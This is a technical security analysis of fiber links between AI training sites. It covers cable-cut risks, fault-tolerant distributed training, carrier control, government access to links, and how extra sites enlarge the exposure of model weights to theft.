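No comparable current figures exist for land cables. American carriers report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission, which has kept the reports confidential since 2004. A rule of thumb from 1990s US data is three cuts a year for every 1,000 miles of long-haul cable, mostly caused by digging. That is nearly 20 times the undersea rate per kilometer, but a crew can usually splice a land cable within a day. By this rule of thumb, a 2,100 km route such as the one NVIDIA may have used between Chicago and Ashburn would have about four cuts a year.

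### Which cuts were deliberate?

Courts have found intent in two recent cases at sea. On December 31, 2025, the cargo ship Fitburg, sailing from St Petersburg to Haifa, dragged its anchor for about 130 km along the bed of the Gulf of Finland. The anchor crossed nine telecommunications and power cables and a gas pipeline, and damaged two of the cables, according to PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage*. On November 5, 2026, a Helsinki court sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months.

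Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage* reports that the judges concluded both men knew the anchor was dragging and let the ship sail on. Both deny wrongdoing, and the captain intends to appeal. Prosecutors did not claim that he had ordered the anchor lowered, and neither account mentions any finding that a government directed the crew. For now, the verdict is evidence that two sailors acted deliberately, but it does not show that Russia attacked the cable.

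In the other conviction, a Taiwanese court sentenced the Chinese captain of the Hong Tai 58 to three years in prison in June 2025 for deliberately damaging a cable between Taiwan and the Penghu islands. That verdict also left open whether a government was involved. Taiwanese officials suspected another freighter, the Shunxing 39, of damaging a Pacific cable in January 2025, but the case appears not to have reached a court.

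Other Baltic cases remain unresolved. The tanker Eagle S severed the Estlink 2 power cable and several other cables on Christmas Day 2024. The Helsinki District Court found that the anchor fell because its securing mechanism failed. It dismissed the case in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, but an appeals court revived it in August 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*). The appeals judges accepted that the first drop could have been an accident. But the crew then falsely told the authorities that both anchors were up, and the ship sailed another 90 km and severed four more cables. The ruling concerns Finland's right to try the three officers. No court has judged their guilt, and they have left the country.

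In November 2024 the Chinese bulk carrier Yi Peng 3 severed two telecommunications cables. Swedish accident investigators found no evidence of intent, according to DW. The Record's *Sweden concludes that it cannot rule out sabotage over subsea cable break* reports that they could not rule out sabotage either, and that Chinese authorities had obstructed their normal procedures. The investigation is therefore weak evidence for either an accident or sabotage.

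In the oldest of these cases, the container ship NewNew Polar Bear dragged its anchor across a gas pipeline in October 2023, and three telecommunications cables failed at about the same time, according to The Maritime Executive's *Captain Pleads Not Guilty as China Prosecutes for Baltic Cable Damage* (2026). Hong Kong prosecutors dropped the criminal damage charge against the captain in November 2026 because they could not reach witnesses in mainland China. He paid a HK$4,000 fine for two safety offenses. Dropping the charge was not an acquittal on the merits, according to PortNews' *Hong Kong drops Baltic gas pipeline damage charge against Chinese boxship captain*.

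Investigators have found that one Baltic break was an accident. In January 2025 the cargo ship Vezhen damaged a cable between Sweden and Latvia. Video footage showed that the ship's anchor had dropped from its bracket, and a prosecutor closed the case, according to the Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025). Officials from several countries on the North and Baltic seas told Martin's publication that their governments were increasingly confident that the Baltic breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. The later Fitburg verdict undermines the claim that the breaks were accidents, but not the claim about the Kremlin.

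The Red Sea cuts of September 2025 were also most likely accidental. Two major cables between Europe and Asia failed near Jeddah, and Microsoft warned its cloud customers of delays. In early assessments, the industry attributed the damage to a commercial ship's anchor. Some suspected Yemen's Houthi movement, which had attacked ships in the area, but there appears to have been no public finding that the cuts were deliberate.

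Saboteurs can cut cables on land without a ship. In April 2022 someone cut long-distance cables at several places around Paris within a few hours. The timing makes an accident very unlikely, but who did it and why is not publicly known. Thieves looking for copper also cut fiber by mistake, with no intention of stopping a training run. American industry groups count thousands of incidents of theft and vandalism a year.

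### Do training runs depend on undersea cables?

The best-documented multi-site links run over land within the United States, including Microsoft's from Wisconsin to Georgia and NVIDIA's test route. Epoch AI assumes that developers would bury fiber along major highways. Its hypothetical 10-gigawatt run would need about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries 200 Tb/s. Excavators are therefore a more relevant danger than ship anchors to a lockstep run between American sites.

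Undersea cables matter more when sites on different continents generate samples for reinforcement learning, as they did for Composer 2. If a cable fails, these sites can keep generating samples for a while with slightly outdated weights. Undersea cables would also matter to a developer that connected sites across the Baltic or put a site in Taiwan.

The cable committee says that most damage causes no disruption because operators reroute the traffic at once. This applies well to a low-communication run that needs 16 Gb/s, but less well to the reference run, which would need 1.6 Tb/s of spare capacity in each direction on another cable. The developer would probably have to reserve that capacity in advance.

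### A cut during a lockstep run

Suppose an excavator cuts the reference run's only cable halfway through an exchange. Light takes 10.5 ms to travel a 2,100 km route, so at the average rate about 2 gigabytes of gradient are in the fiber at that moment. Any data still on the sender's side of the cut never arrives. The receiving equipment detects the loss of light within milliseconds.

If a second route is ready, network equipment can move the traffic there. Telecommunications systems are commonly designed to switch within 50 ms, while routers that must work out a new path may take seconds. The network cards then resend the missing packets, and the run continues after a slightly longer step. But Oracle's Kannan Raj told a conference covered by RCR Wireless News that RDMA, which GPUs in different machines use to exchange data, is "very very unforgiving" of poor network performance. Even a brief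 link outage can cause problems.

How long the software waits depends on its settings. In recent versions of NVIDIA's communication library, a network card by default waits for a reply for about

4.096 microseconds × 2²⁰ ≈ 4.3 seconds

and tries seven times, so the connection fails after roughly 30 seconds. PyTorch, the most common training framework, has a separate default limit of ten minutes for an exchange that makes no progress. Developers can change both. A longer limit lets a run survive slow rerouting, but wastes more GPU time when the cable is really broken.

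When the time limit expires, the job usually aborts and restarts from its last checkpoint. If the run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, it loses 15 minutes of work on average. Restarting thousands of machines might take another 20 minutes, so a one-minute cut could delay the run by 35 minutes.

Better software can avoid most of this loss, because a cable cut destroys no data at either site. With data parallelism, both sites still have the weights from the last completed step in memory, so one of them can continue alone. Choosing which one is difficult because each site can detect only that it has lost contact with the other. If both continue, they produce two different models that the developer can't easily merge. The operator therefore needs either a rule set in advance, such as "Chicago continues and Ashburn stops", or a small computer at a third location that both sites can reach over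 another network to find out which should continue.

The remaining site has half the computing power. It can process half as much text in each 10-second step, or process the full batch in 20 seconds. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds only part of the model, so the remaining site needs a recent checkpoint of the other site's layers and enough memory to hold them before it can continue training.

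Once a crew repairs the cable, the idle site needs a current 10 TB checkpoint, which the link can carry in 50 seconds at the run's average rate. An eavesdropper who had missed the starting weights could cut the cable to cause this transfer and record it, but encryption would make the recording useless.

### Runs that don't wait

Low-communication training such as DiLoCo gives the operator more time to restore the link. With 100 local steps between exchanges, the reference run uses the link only every 1,000 seconds, so a brief outage between exchanges causes no delay. But in the original DiLoCo, every site waits at the next exchange until the link is restored, so a 12-hour repair would stall the run almost as long as it would stall a lockstep run.

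Google's newer version removes that wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* explains the choice by analogy with a theorem about distributed databases. When a network splits, a system can keep all its copies identical or keep all its parts working, but not both. Unlike lockstep training, which keeps the copies identical, Decoupled DiLoCo keeps the remaining learners (groups of chips) working.

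In simulated clusters, each chip failed once a year on average, so with 1.2 million chips, one would fail about every 26 seconds. Conventional training that could drop failed chips and continue spent 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 70% for training with two learners and 88% with eight. A model with 5 billion weights scored about the same on text tests with eight learners as with conventional training (69.8 against 69.7), and slightly worse on tests with images (58.6 against 59.4).

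But continuing without the others can harm the model. In another test, with chips of different speeds, the central syncer either waited for all eight learners or went ahead with as few as one. Not waiting kept the chips fully busy but lowered the average score on image tests from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short grace period for slower learners raised it to 37.0.

All these failures were simulated chip faults, and nobody appears to have published a test in which a cable cut splits a frontier-scale run. A failed learner stops, but a site behind a broken cable keeps computing. If the syncer is at the other site, the isolated site trains alone on its old copy of the weights. When the link returns, the syncer's newer weights can overwrite that copy before the isolated site's work has been merged. With two equal sites, a day-long cut could then waste half of the day's computation.

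### What an idle hour costs

Suppose the reference run uses 100,000 GPUs in racks of 72. Epoch AI puts the price of such a rack at about $3 million, and its figures imply another $1.8 million per rack for the building and about 0.2 megawatts of power. If the racks last four years and the buildings fifteen, and electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour, an hour costs about

$119,000 + $19,000 + $16,000 = $154,000

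for hardware, buildings and electricity. Newer chips cost more, and idle chips use less power. The estimate also leaves out staff and the commercial cost of finishing a model late, which could be larger than everything else.

A 12-hour cut that idles both sites would therefore cost about $1.8 million, or half that if one site continued. Burying a second 2,100 km route would cost about $111 million at Epoch AI's price of $53,000 per kilometer. The old rule of thumb is about four cuts a year. If each takes 12 hours to repair, both sites would be idle for about 47 hours a year, at a cost of $7.2 million, so a new route would take about 15 years to pay for itself. Most developers would do better to lease a second route on existing cable, but they would then depend on the carrier to tell them where the cable runs.

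### Two routes that share a duct

If two routes fail independently and each is down 0.1% of the time, both are down for

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose both pass through the same duct for a few kilometers, and that this segment is down 0.01% of the time. The shared segment alone adds about 53 minutes a year, 100 times as much as the rest.

| Arrangement | Expected downtime per year | Cost of idle time |
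|---|---|---|
| One route, down 0.1% of the time | 8.8 hours | $1.3 million |
| Two independent routes | 32 seconds | $1,300 |
| Two routes with a shared segment | 53 minutes | $136,000 |

The costs hold only if training resumes as soon as the link is restored. If the 53 minutes of downtime were split into 50 short interruptions, each followed by a 35-minute restart, the run would lose another 29 hours, worth about $4.5 million. An operator therefore needs to estimate the number of interruptions as well as their total length.

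Carriers often share conduits because digging is expensive and they lease space from one another. Durairajan, Barford and colleagues mapped American long-haul fiber in *InterTubes* (2015) and found that about 90% of the 542 conduits were shared by at least two major carriers, and more than half by at least four. Buying from two carriers doesn't guarantee two separate routes. In 2001, a train fire in a Baltimore tunnel damaged cables that belonged to several carriers.

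Maps often don't show whether two cables share a route, because many mark only the cities a cable connects, and carriers keep exact routes confidential for commercial and security reasons. A contract may promise "diverse" routes without saying how far apart they must be. It may also require them only on the long-haul section and not in the last few hundred meters, where both cables may enter the site through one manhole. A carrier may also move a customer's traffic to another cable during maintenance and leave it there.

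A developer can ask for the coordinates of both routes from building to building and require the carrier to get approval before moving either one. It can also monitor the round-trip delay. A 100 km detour adds about 1 ms, so a lasting change suggests that the carrier has moved the traffic.

Even separate routes protect against sabotage much less than the 32-second figure would imply. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the cables fail independently, but a saboteur can cut both in one night, or wait for an accident on the first and then cut the second. A third route makes this harder. A cheaper precaution is to make the run able to continue at one site. Then, even if an attacker cuts every cable, the run loses only about half its computing power until crews repair them.

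## Who controls the fiber, and which governments can reach it?

Most developers depend on a carrier for at least part of the route between their training sites. The carrier may own only the fiber, or it may run all the equipment on the link. Hackers who break into the carrier, or a government with power over it, may be able to use whatever the carrier controls. If the developer encrypts the traffic at its own sites and keeps the keys, the carrier, hackers and governments can't read it in transit. They can still interrupt the link, find out where it runs and often measure the traffic.

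### Four ways to get a link

A developer can build its own fiber or lease dark fiber, a wavelength or a managed service. Carriers often sell several of these. The American carrier Zayo, for example, offers dark fiber, wavelengths, and Ethernet and internet services.

A customer that leases dark fiber, often for about 20 years, gets strands in the carrier's cable and attaches its own transponders at both ends. On a long route it also needs amplifiers, which usually sit in the carrier's huts beside other customers' equipment. The customer's technicians may visit the huts to work on the amplifiers, or the carrier's staff may do that work for them.

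When a customer leases a wavelength, the carrier runs the amplifiers and transponders, and the customer gets a port at each site. QTS, which runs data centers for others, uses wavelength services from the carrier Lumen, according to Converge Digest. In a managed service, the carrier also runs the routers, sometimes including those in the customer's building, and may offer encryption as an extra.

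| | Owned fiber | Leased dark fiber | Leased wavelength | Managed service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the transmission equipment | Developer | Developer | Carrier | Carrier, which also runs the routers |
| Enters amplifier huts | Developer's staff and contractors | Carrier's staff, often the developer's too | Carrier's staff | Carrier's staff |
| Has the route records | Developer and its builders | Carrier, and the developer if the contract requires it | Carrier | Carrier |
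| Repairs a cut cable | Developer's contractors | Carrier | Carrier | Carrier |
| Holds the encryption keys | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it encrypts before the carrier's port | Often the carrier, unless the developer adds its own encryption |

These are the usual arrangements, and contracts vary.

Few companies build their own long routes, because it is slow and expensive. Lumen's chief financial officer said of new long-haul routes that "the economics stink", according to Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new ‘monster' customer*. Even the richest companies lease fiber. Google signed a dark-fiber deal with Verizon worth over $1 billion in July 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks*. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports the analyst Dylan Patel's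 estimate that Microsoft's contracts with fiber companies are worth over $10 billion.

The last row of the table matters most for keeping the model secret. A developer that encrypts its traffic before it reaches the carrier's equipment can use any of the four options without exposing its weights to the carrier.

### The companies behind one cluster

In October 2026 the cloud company WhiteFiber began selling access to a cluster that spans two QTS data centers 83 km apart. The sites are in Georgia, according to DriveNets' *Scale-across AI*. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 12 strands of Zayo's dark fiber connect them. DriveNets supplies the network between the sites, and WEKA supplies the storage.

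WhiteFiber claims a capacity of 136 Tb/s and a round trip of 0.9 ms. That capacity is 85 times the reference run's average rate in one direction. Light can travel at most 90 km of fiber and back in 0.9 ms, so the cable can't make much of a detour. The link may be short enough to need no amplifier hut.

A developer training a model on this cluster would have to trust WhiteFiber, which runs it. Zayo could tap or disconnect the fiber, and QTS controls the rooms where the fiber enters the buildings. If WhiteFiber encrypted the link in its own equipment, neither Zayo nor QTS could read the traffic from the fiber, but QTS would still house the machines. DriveNets' network and WEKA's storage products would also work inside the encrypted boundary, where the network may handle gradients in plaintext and the storage may hold checkpoints. A malicious software update to either product could expose the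 weights.

With encryption, the developer would therefore no longer have to trust Zayo with the model, but it would still have to trust most of the other companies. WhiteFiber (2026) and Lagonsin describe the speed of the link in detail and do not mention encryption. Such announcements often leave out security features, so the omission is only weak evidence that the link is unencrypted. Neither source makes clear who runs the transponders or who can log in to the network equipment remotely. A customer would need to know both before putting valuable weights on the cluster.

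### NVIDIA's and Meta's plans

In mid-2026 several outlets reported that NVIDIA was buying dark fiber across the United States. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Acquires Large US Dark Fiber Network* described routes with as many as 100 fiber pairs and a potential capacity of 7.6 petabits per second. The analyst firm Needham estimated the network's cost at $5–10 billion, according to *NVIDIA скупает по всей Америке «тёмное волокно»* (Antipov, 2026). NVIDIA does not appear to have confirmed any of these figures.

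In the expansion Zayo confirmed in August, by contrast, Zayo will own the new fiber, over 8,000 miles in total, and run the network itself (Casper, 2026, *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*). NVIDIA is one of the first customers. The work covers six new routes and new cable along ten existing ones, and NVIDIA is leasing fiber on eight more. Zayo expects to finish the first routes in 2027 and the rest by 2030.

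On these routes NVIDIA will thus be a tenant, and Zayo's crews will maintain the cable. NVIDIA will also share the cable with other customers. Zayo's chief executive told Fierce Network that cables on popular routes hold at least 1,728 fibers. If NVIDIA took 100 pairs in such a cable, it would use about 12% of the fibers. Crews working on other customers' fibers would open the same splice boxes.

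Meta plans to build its own cable across the Atlantic but will still depend on partners. Meta's *Announcing Petal, a First-of-its-Kind Transoceanic Subsea Cable* (2026) describes a 7,000 km, 1 Pb/s cable from the United States to France, due to enter service in 2029. The Japanese companies NEC and Sumitomo Electric are helping to develop it, and the French carrier Orange is working on the landing in France.

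A cable of this length needs around 100 repeaters, the undersea equivalent of amplifier huts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new transoceanic undersea cable boasts a whopping petabit of bandwidth*. Meta presents Petal as general internet infrastructure and doesn't mention AI training, but the cable could carry training traffic. Its capacity would equal the average one-way rate of 625 reference runs, and a round trip of about 70 ms is short compared with a 10-second training step.

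### What Salt Typhoon reached

Hackers can exploit a carrier's position without physical access to its cables. Salt Typhoon refers to both a group of Chinese-linked hackers and their campaign against telecommunications companies, which became public in 2024. According to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*, US officials have alleged that the hackers targeted nine carriers, including Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen, and stole call audio and a large quantity of call records. The FBI also said the hackers copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. China denies involvement.

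In August 2025 US agencies and their allies published a technical account of the hackers' methods. The hackers had broken into large backbone routers, often through known flaws that operators had not fixed, and changed the settings to keep their access. They then copied traffic using built-in router functions that engineers use to diagnose faults, so they needed no splitter.

Officials had received an earlier warning in a June 2022 report commissioned by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which called the state of American telecommunications "perilous and untenable". According to CNA, the report warned that international connections between carriers could give attackers "trusted" access to US networks. CISA withheld it for four years, until a lawsuit made it public. The warning matters less for a dedicated fiber between two training sites, because its traffic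 doesn't pass through those connections.

The same intrusion would give a hacker fairly little if the link were encrypted dark fiber. The traffic never passes through the carrier's routers, so the hacker can't copy it remotely. The carrier's office systems might contain route maps, maintenance schedules and customer names, which would help someone plan a cut or a tap, though a tap would capture only ciphertext.

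A hacker can do more to a leased wavelength, because the carrier controls its optical equipment remotely. A hacker who broke into that control system could switch the wavelength off, or perhaps reroute it through fiber that an accomplice has tapped. The contents stay safe if the developer encrypted them first.

A managed service is much more exposed if the carrier's routers handle plaintext. Copying the reference run's full 1.6 Tb/s to a distant computer would be hard to hide, but a thief doesn't need all of it. A copy of the model is 2 TB, which would take about four and a half hours to send out of the network at 1 Gb/s.

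Stealing the keys may be even easier, and a different Chinese group has been linked to such a theft. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) covers attacks on SD-WAN, a technology in which a central controller sets up encrypted connections among an organization's sites. Cisco researchers found that hackers had broken into the company's SD-WAN controllers and installed malware that extracts encryption keys for the data. The hackers' infrastructure overlapped considerably with that of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group known for targeting American infrastructure.

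In Cisco's design, each site's router normally sends its keys to the controller, which distributes them to the other sites. One compromised controller can therefore expose many connections, even if they all use strong encryption. Nothing suggests that these hackers reached a training link. But the case is good evidence that a developer shouldn't let a carrier run the system that handles its keys, and that one that runs its own controller has to protect it as carefully as the model weights.

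### What the carrier still controls

End-to-end encryption keeps the model secret whether or not the carrier is honest, as long as the carrier doesn't have the keys and the equipment at both sites is trustworthy. Anyone who bribes a technician, hacks a router or obtains a secret court order against the carrier gets ciphertext. But encryption protects only the contents of the traffic.

Encryption doesn't stop the carrier from disconnecting the link, whether by mistake, under a government order, or because a hacker has taken over its equipment. The developer therefore still needs a separate second route or a training run that can continue at one site.

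Developers also have little control over whether fiber routes stay secret. Zayo has published the end points of its new routes, which include Denver to Chicago and Atlanta to Ashburn. Its executives told Fierce Network that building them requires dealing with hundreds of municipalities. According to Transformer, governments looking for large training projects could easily track the fiber construction. A saboteur can therefore find the general path of many cables from public records. The carrier's records are still useful to a saboteur because they can show which strands a developer uses and where the splices and huts are.

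A developer can hide its traffic pattern better on dark fiber than on a leased wavelength, even when the data is equally well encrypted on both. It can use its own optical encryptors on dark fiber, but on a leased wavelength it usually has to encrypt packets instead, and the carrier can measure their sizes and timing unless the developer pads the traffic.

### How governments compel access

In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets a secret court order a carrier, landlord or other person to help the government watch a foreign power or its agents, and to keep that help secret. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to build wiretapping capability into their networks. That requirement doesn't cover facilities that carry traffic for private networks. A carrier also doesn't have to decrypt a customer's traffic unless it provided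 the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

Under the 1994 act, too, what a carrier must hand over depends on who holds the encryption keys. A carrier that sells managed encryption may have to remove it, whereas one that leases out dark fiber can hand over only the encrypted signal. The government could still go directly to the developer with a warrant or another legal demand.

British law gives the government more power over encryption. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can, with a judge's approval, authorize bulk interception of communications that people abroad send or receive. They can also issue a technical capability notice, which may require an operator to keep the ability to remove encryption it applied itself. The recipient normally can't reveal the notice. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest protection for cloud backups from British users after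 reportedly receiving one.

The act's definition of a telecommunications operator seems to cover anyone who controls a communication system in the United Kingdom, even a private one. A developer with a British training site might therefore receive a notice for its own link. No public case has tested this.

China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep secret what they learn about it. Its counterterrorism law requires telecommunications and internet companies to help the security services with technical access and decryption. Chinese companies such as Huawei deny that the law could force them to spy abroad, and the intelligence law says that cooperation must follow the law. That condition offers little protection, because China has no courts independent of the Communist Party in which a company could challenge a demand.

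All three countries can compel a carrier to help in secret. They differ mainly in how far the law limits the demand and whether anyone independent reviews it. For a developer that holds its own encryption keys, these differences matter more at its own sites than at the carrier.

### When the route crosses a border

When a cable crosses a border, a second government has power over the staff and buildings on its side. If the cable only passes through that country, the government can order it tapped or disconnected, but it can't get the developer's encryption keys from the carrier, because the carrier never had them.

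The developer is much more exposed if one of the training sites is in that country. The site has to decrypt the traffic to use it, so both the keys and the plaintext are subject to local law. In data parallelism, the site also holds the whole model. The government can demand access from the developer's local subsidiary, or seize the machines, without touching the fiber.

Sending traffic across a border can also weaken a company's protection against its own government. The NSA collected Google's and Yahoo's traffic in Britain, outside the US surveillance court's supervision. One end of Petal would come under French law, which allows France's intelligence services to intercept international communications with operators' help.

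### Cable licenses and foreign equipment

An undersea cable that connects the United States to another country needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). If the applicants have significant foreign ownership, a group of agencies led by the Justice Department usually reviews the security risks first. The FCC tightened its rules in August 2025. By default, it now refuses a license to any company controlled by a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China and Russia. Applicants must also certify that they have a plan for managing cyber and physical risks, and that the cable will not use equipment on the FCC's list of security threats, which includes equipment from Huawei and ZTE.

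The new rules also bar license holders from making new agreements that let a company controlled by a foreign adversary install, own or manage the terminal equipment where a cable ends. This addresses the right weakness, because whoever runs that equipment can read any traffic the customer has not encrypted.

None of these licensing rules applies to a land cable between two American sites, so they don't cover the best-documented training links. Equipment restrictions are broader. Since 2022 the FCC has refused to approve new Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment for sale in the United States, although older equipment can remain in use.

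A congressional investigation, described as bipartisan in *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026), suggests that such restrictions can leave gaps. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that three state-owned Chinese carriers kept equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States after federal crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. That is weak evidence that the carrier took part, because internet traffic passes through many networks whose owners know nothing about it. The equipment is more relevant here, because a hostile carrier with space in a shared data center may be a few rooms away from the panels where other companies' fibers end.

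The European Union has no common cable license, and member states grant their own permits. In 2025 the European Commission published an action plan to prevent, detect and repair damage to undersea cables. It followed the plan in 2026 with recommended security measures and more money for cable projects. In January 2026 it also proposed a law that would let the EU require telecommunications operators to remove equipment from high-risk foreign suppliers.

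The EU's main binding rules are in the NIS2 directive, which covers carriers, cloud providers and data center companies. It requires them to manage security risks, report serious incidents and use encryption where appropriate. It doesn't specify who should hold the keys, so a company could comply while using a managed service that lets the carrier decrypt everything.

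## How much does each added site enlarge what must be defended?

With data parallelism, each training site holds a full copy of the model, so a second site gives thieves a second place to steal it from. It also brings new staff, contractors, network equipment and remote logins. With pipeline parallelism, a site may hold only part of the model. A site that only stores encrypted checkpoints or forwards encrypted traffic adds much less to defend. But sites usually share software and administrators, so an attacker who gets into one may be able to reach the others.

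### What comes with a new site

The weights are usually the most valuable thing at a training site. They are in the chips' memory during training and on disk in checkpoints, often near the training data and source code. The site also needs keys for its encrypted links, and credentials that identify its machines to the rest of the company's systems.

A new site needs guards, electricians, cleaners and technicians to replace failed chips. Few of these workers need to log in to the training machines, but they can get close to them. RAND (2024), an American research institute that consulted more than 30 experts on protecting model weights, warns that encryption alone doesn't stop an intruder with physical access. The intruder can install a device that records a legitimate user's password and come back later for the data.

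Administrators also need to control the machines remotely. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the small management processor on each server's motherboard, which administrators use to restart the server and update its built-in software even when the operating system isn't running. An intruder who takes over this processor can therefore bypass the operating system's defenses. A developer will probably run much of a new site from an existing one, so these controls have to be reachable over the network between the two sites.

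*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, points out that stolen weights can leave through the management network. A developer that watches only the training link could miss them. IAPS is also concerned about defenses that several vendors share responsibility for. WhiteFiber's two-site cluster, for example, depends on four other companies.

Guo and Tomlinson write that connecting data centers exposes their internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic. If the link is well encrypted, the encryptors and routers at each end are more likely targets than the fiber, and each new link requires more of both devices.

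### What each kind of site holds

| What the site does | What a thief inside could read |
|---|---|
| Trains with data parallelism | The whole model, the optimizer's averages and the site's training data |
| Trains with pipeline parallelism | The site's own layers and the intermediate results it receives |
| Generates samples for reinforcement learning | A recent copy of the whole model, and the samples |
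| Stores checkpoints | Nothing, if the developer encrypts them first and keeps the keys elsewhere; otherwise the whole model |
| Relays traffic | Nothing, if only the end sites have the keys; otherwise everything that passes through |

Storage sites are easy to neglect. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate way to steal a model, because a thief can use them to avoid the defenses around the main copy. Some are deliberate backups, while others are forgotten old checkpoints or temporary copies. In one of RAND's examples, attackers got Uber's user data from database backups in a less secure part of the company's systems. RAND considers it critical to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, even at the second of its five security levels.

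RAND and IAPS count the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, since a transfer of several terabytes is hard to hide. Training across sites weakens this advantage. In the reference run, a stolen copy of the model would make up only 1/8,640 of a site's daily outgoing traffic. The developer can still restrict the training link so that it sends data only to the other site, but this works only if the border equipment is secure.

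A site that generates samples needs a fast connection for incoming weights but only a slow one for outgoing text. Suppose it produces a million tokens a second and sends 4 bytes for each, or 4 megabytes per second. If the developer capped the outgoing connection at that rate, exporting 2 TB of weights would take almost six days and leave no room for samples. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of the traffic would need about 19 months.

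RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a site that runs finished models and uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. A site that generates samples could use them too, taking in weights through a fast diode and sending out text through a slow one. But RAND's design assumes fixed software and limited connectivity, so a site that receives new weights every ten minutes would need a modified version.

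### A full copy at every site

In ordinary data parallelism, each added training site holds another full copy of the model. *PowerScale* (Mehboob and Zink, 2026) describes a low-communication version in which a central aggregator sends the current model to every site at the start of each round. The paper's own system adds regional aggregators, which combine updates from nearby sites before sending them over long distances.

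Mehboob and Zink designed their system to save energy. In a simulation with 100 sites, it used up to 3.9 times less energy than sending every update to one central aggregator. A real run on that scale would have 100 buildings with the full model, plus any aggregators located elsewhere. Few developers would spread a frontier model so widely, but the example shows how a good engineering reason for adding sites can conflict with RAND's advice to keep copies in few places.

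### Keeping the first and last layers at home

Pipeline parallelism allows a developer to rent computers without giving their owner the whole model. *GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company could keep the input and output layers in its own building and train the middle layers in a public cloud. The cloud would then never receive the training text directly.

The difficulty is that the sites waste time waiting for each other. In the usual schedule, each stage of the pipeline alternates between a forward pass on one piece of the batch and a backward pass on an earlier piece. If the results for the backward pass are still on their way from a distant site, the chips sit idle. GeoPipe gives them extra forward passes at the start of each step, so that they have other work to do while the results travel. With ΔN extra passes, the one-way delay it can hide is

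ΔN × (T_F + T_B) / 2

where T_F and T_B are the times for one forward and one backward pass. If these take 10 and 20 ms, one extra pass hides 15 ms, more than the 10.5 ms that a signal took each way on NVIDIA's link. Each extra pass uses more of the chips' memory, which limits how far this can go.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three regions, joined by optical links with a total capacity of 3.2 Tb/s over 120 km. They trained two versions of Llama 2, the larger with 72 billion weights by their count. GeoPipe cut the share of time lost to idle gaps by up to 79% and made the average training step about 9% faster. The experiment did not test whether the cloud could reconstruct the missing layers or the training text.

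The protection depends on how much stays at home. In a Llama-style model with 70 billion weights, a vocabulary of 32,000 and 8,192 numbers per token, the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back contain

2 × 32,000 × 8,192 ≈ 524 million weights

If the company kept only these tables, the cloud would have over 99% of the model. The text would be poorly protected too. The input table turns a given token into the same list of numbers every time, so the cloud could match the most frequent lists to common words, as codebreakers do with simple substitution ciphers.

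Keeping a few complete layers on the company's own site is much better, because those layers mix each token with its context before any data leaves the site. Dai and colleagues' pipeline had eight stages. If a company kept the first and last of eight equal stages, the cloud would hold three-quarters of the layers.

RAND calls it an open question whether part of a model would be useful to a thief. RAND was discussing attacks that work out weights from a model's answers, but the question also applies here. A thief with the middle layers could hold them fixed and train new first and last layers on public text. This would probably cost far less than training a whole model, since the stolen layers contain much of what the model has learned, but Dai and colleagues did not measure it. If the company had started from a published model, the thief could download the original first and last layers and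 adjust them. Having only part of a model is therefore little obstacle to a thief unless the missing part is both large and secret.

Backups can also remove the protection gained by splitting a model's layers between two sites in a pipeline. If each site keeps a copy of the other's layers in case a cable is cut, each has the whole model again, unless the copies are encrypted and the keys stay elsewhere until an emergency.

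### Four sites with a 2% risk each

Suppose a run uses data parallelism across four sites, and each has a 2% chance per year that an attacker gets in and copies the weights. If the four chances are independent, the chance that at least one site loses the model is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁴ = 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

If attackers had a 2% chance of breaking into each site, independent of the others, they would have a 37% chance of breaking into at least one of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical network. The 2% is only an illustration, because there are no reliable public figures for how often attackers break into AI data centers.

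With a pipeline, a thief who wants every layer has to break into all four sites. If the chances are independent, this has a probability of

0.02⁴ = 0.00000016

or about one in six million per year. But independence is a poor assumption for sites that belong to one company. They usually run the same training software on the same kinds of servers, so one undiscovered flaw may open all of them. RAND notes that states invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used software because they can reuse them at little extra cost. The same administrators may also have accounts at every site.

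Suppose each site's 2% risk consists of a 1% risk specific to that site and a 1% risk that an attacker takes over a management system that controls all four sites.

| How the attacker gets in | At least one site | All four sites |
|---|---|---|
| Each site separately, 2% risk each | 7.8% | One in six million |
| Half of each site's risk comes from the shared system | 4.9% | 1% |
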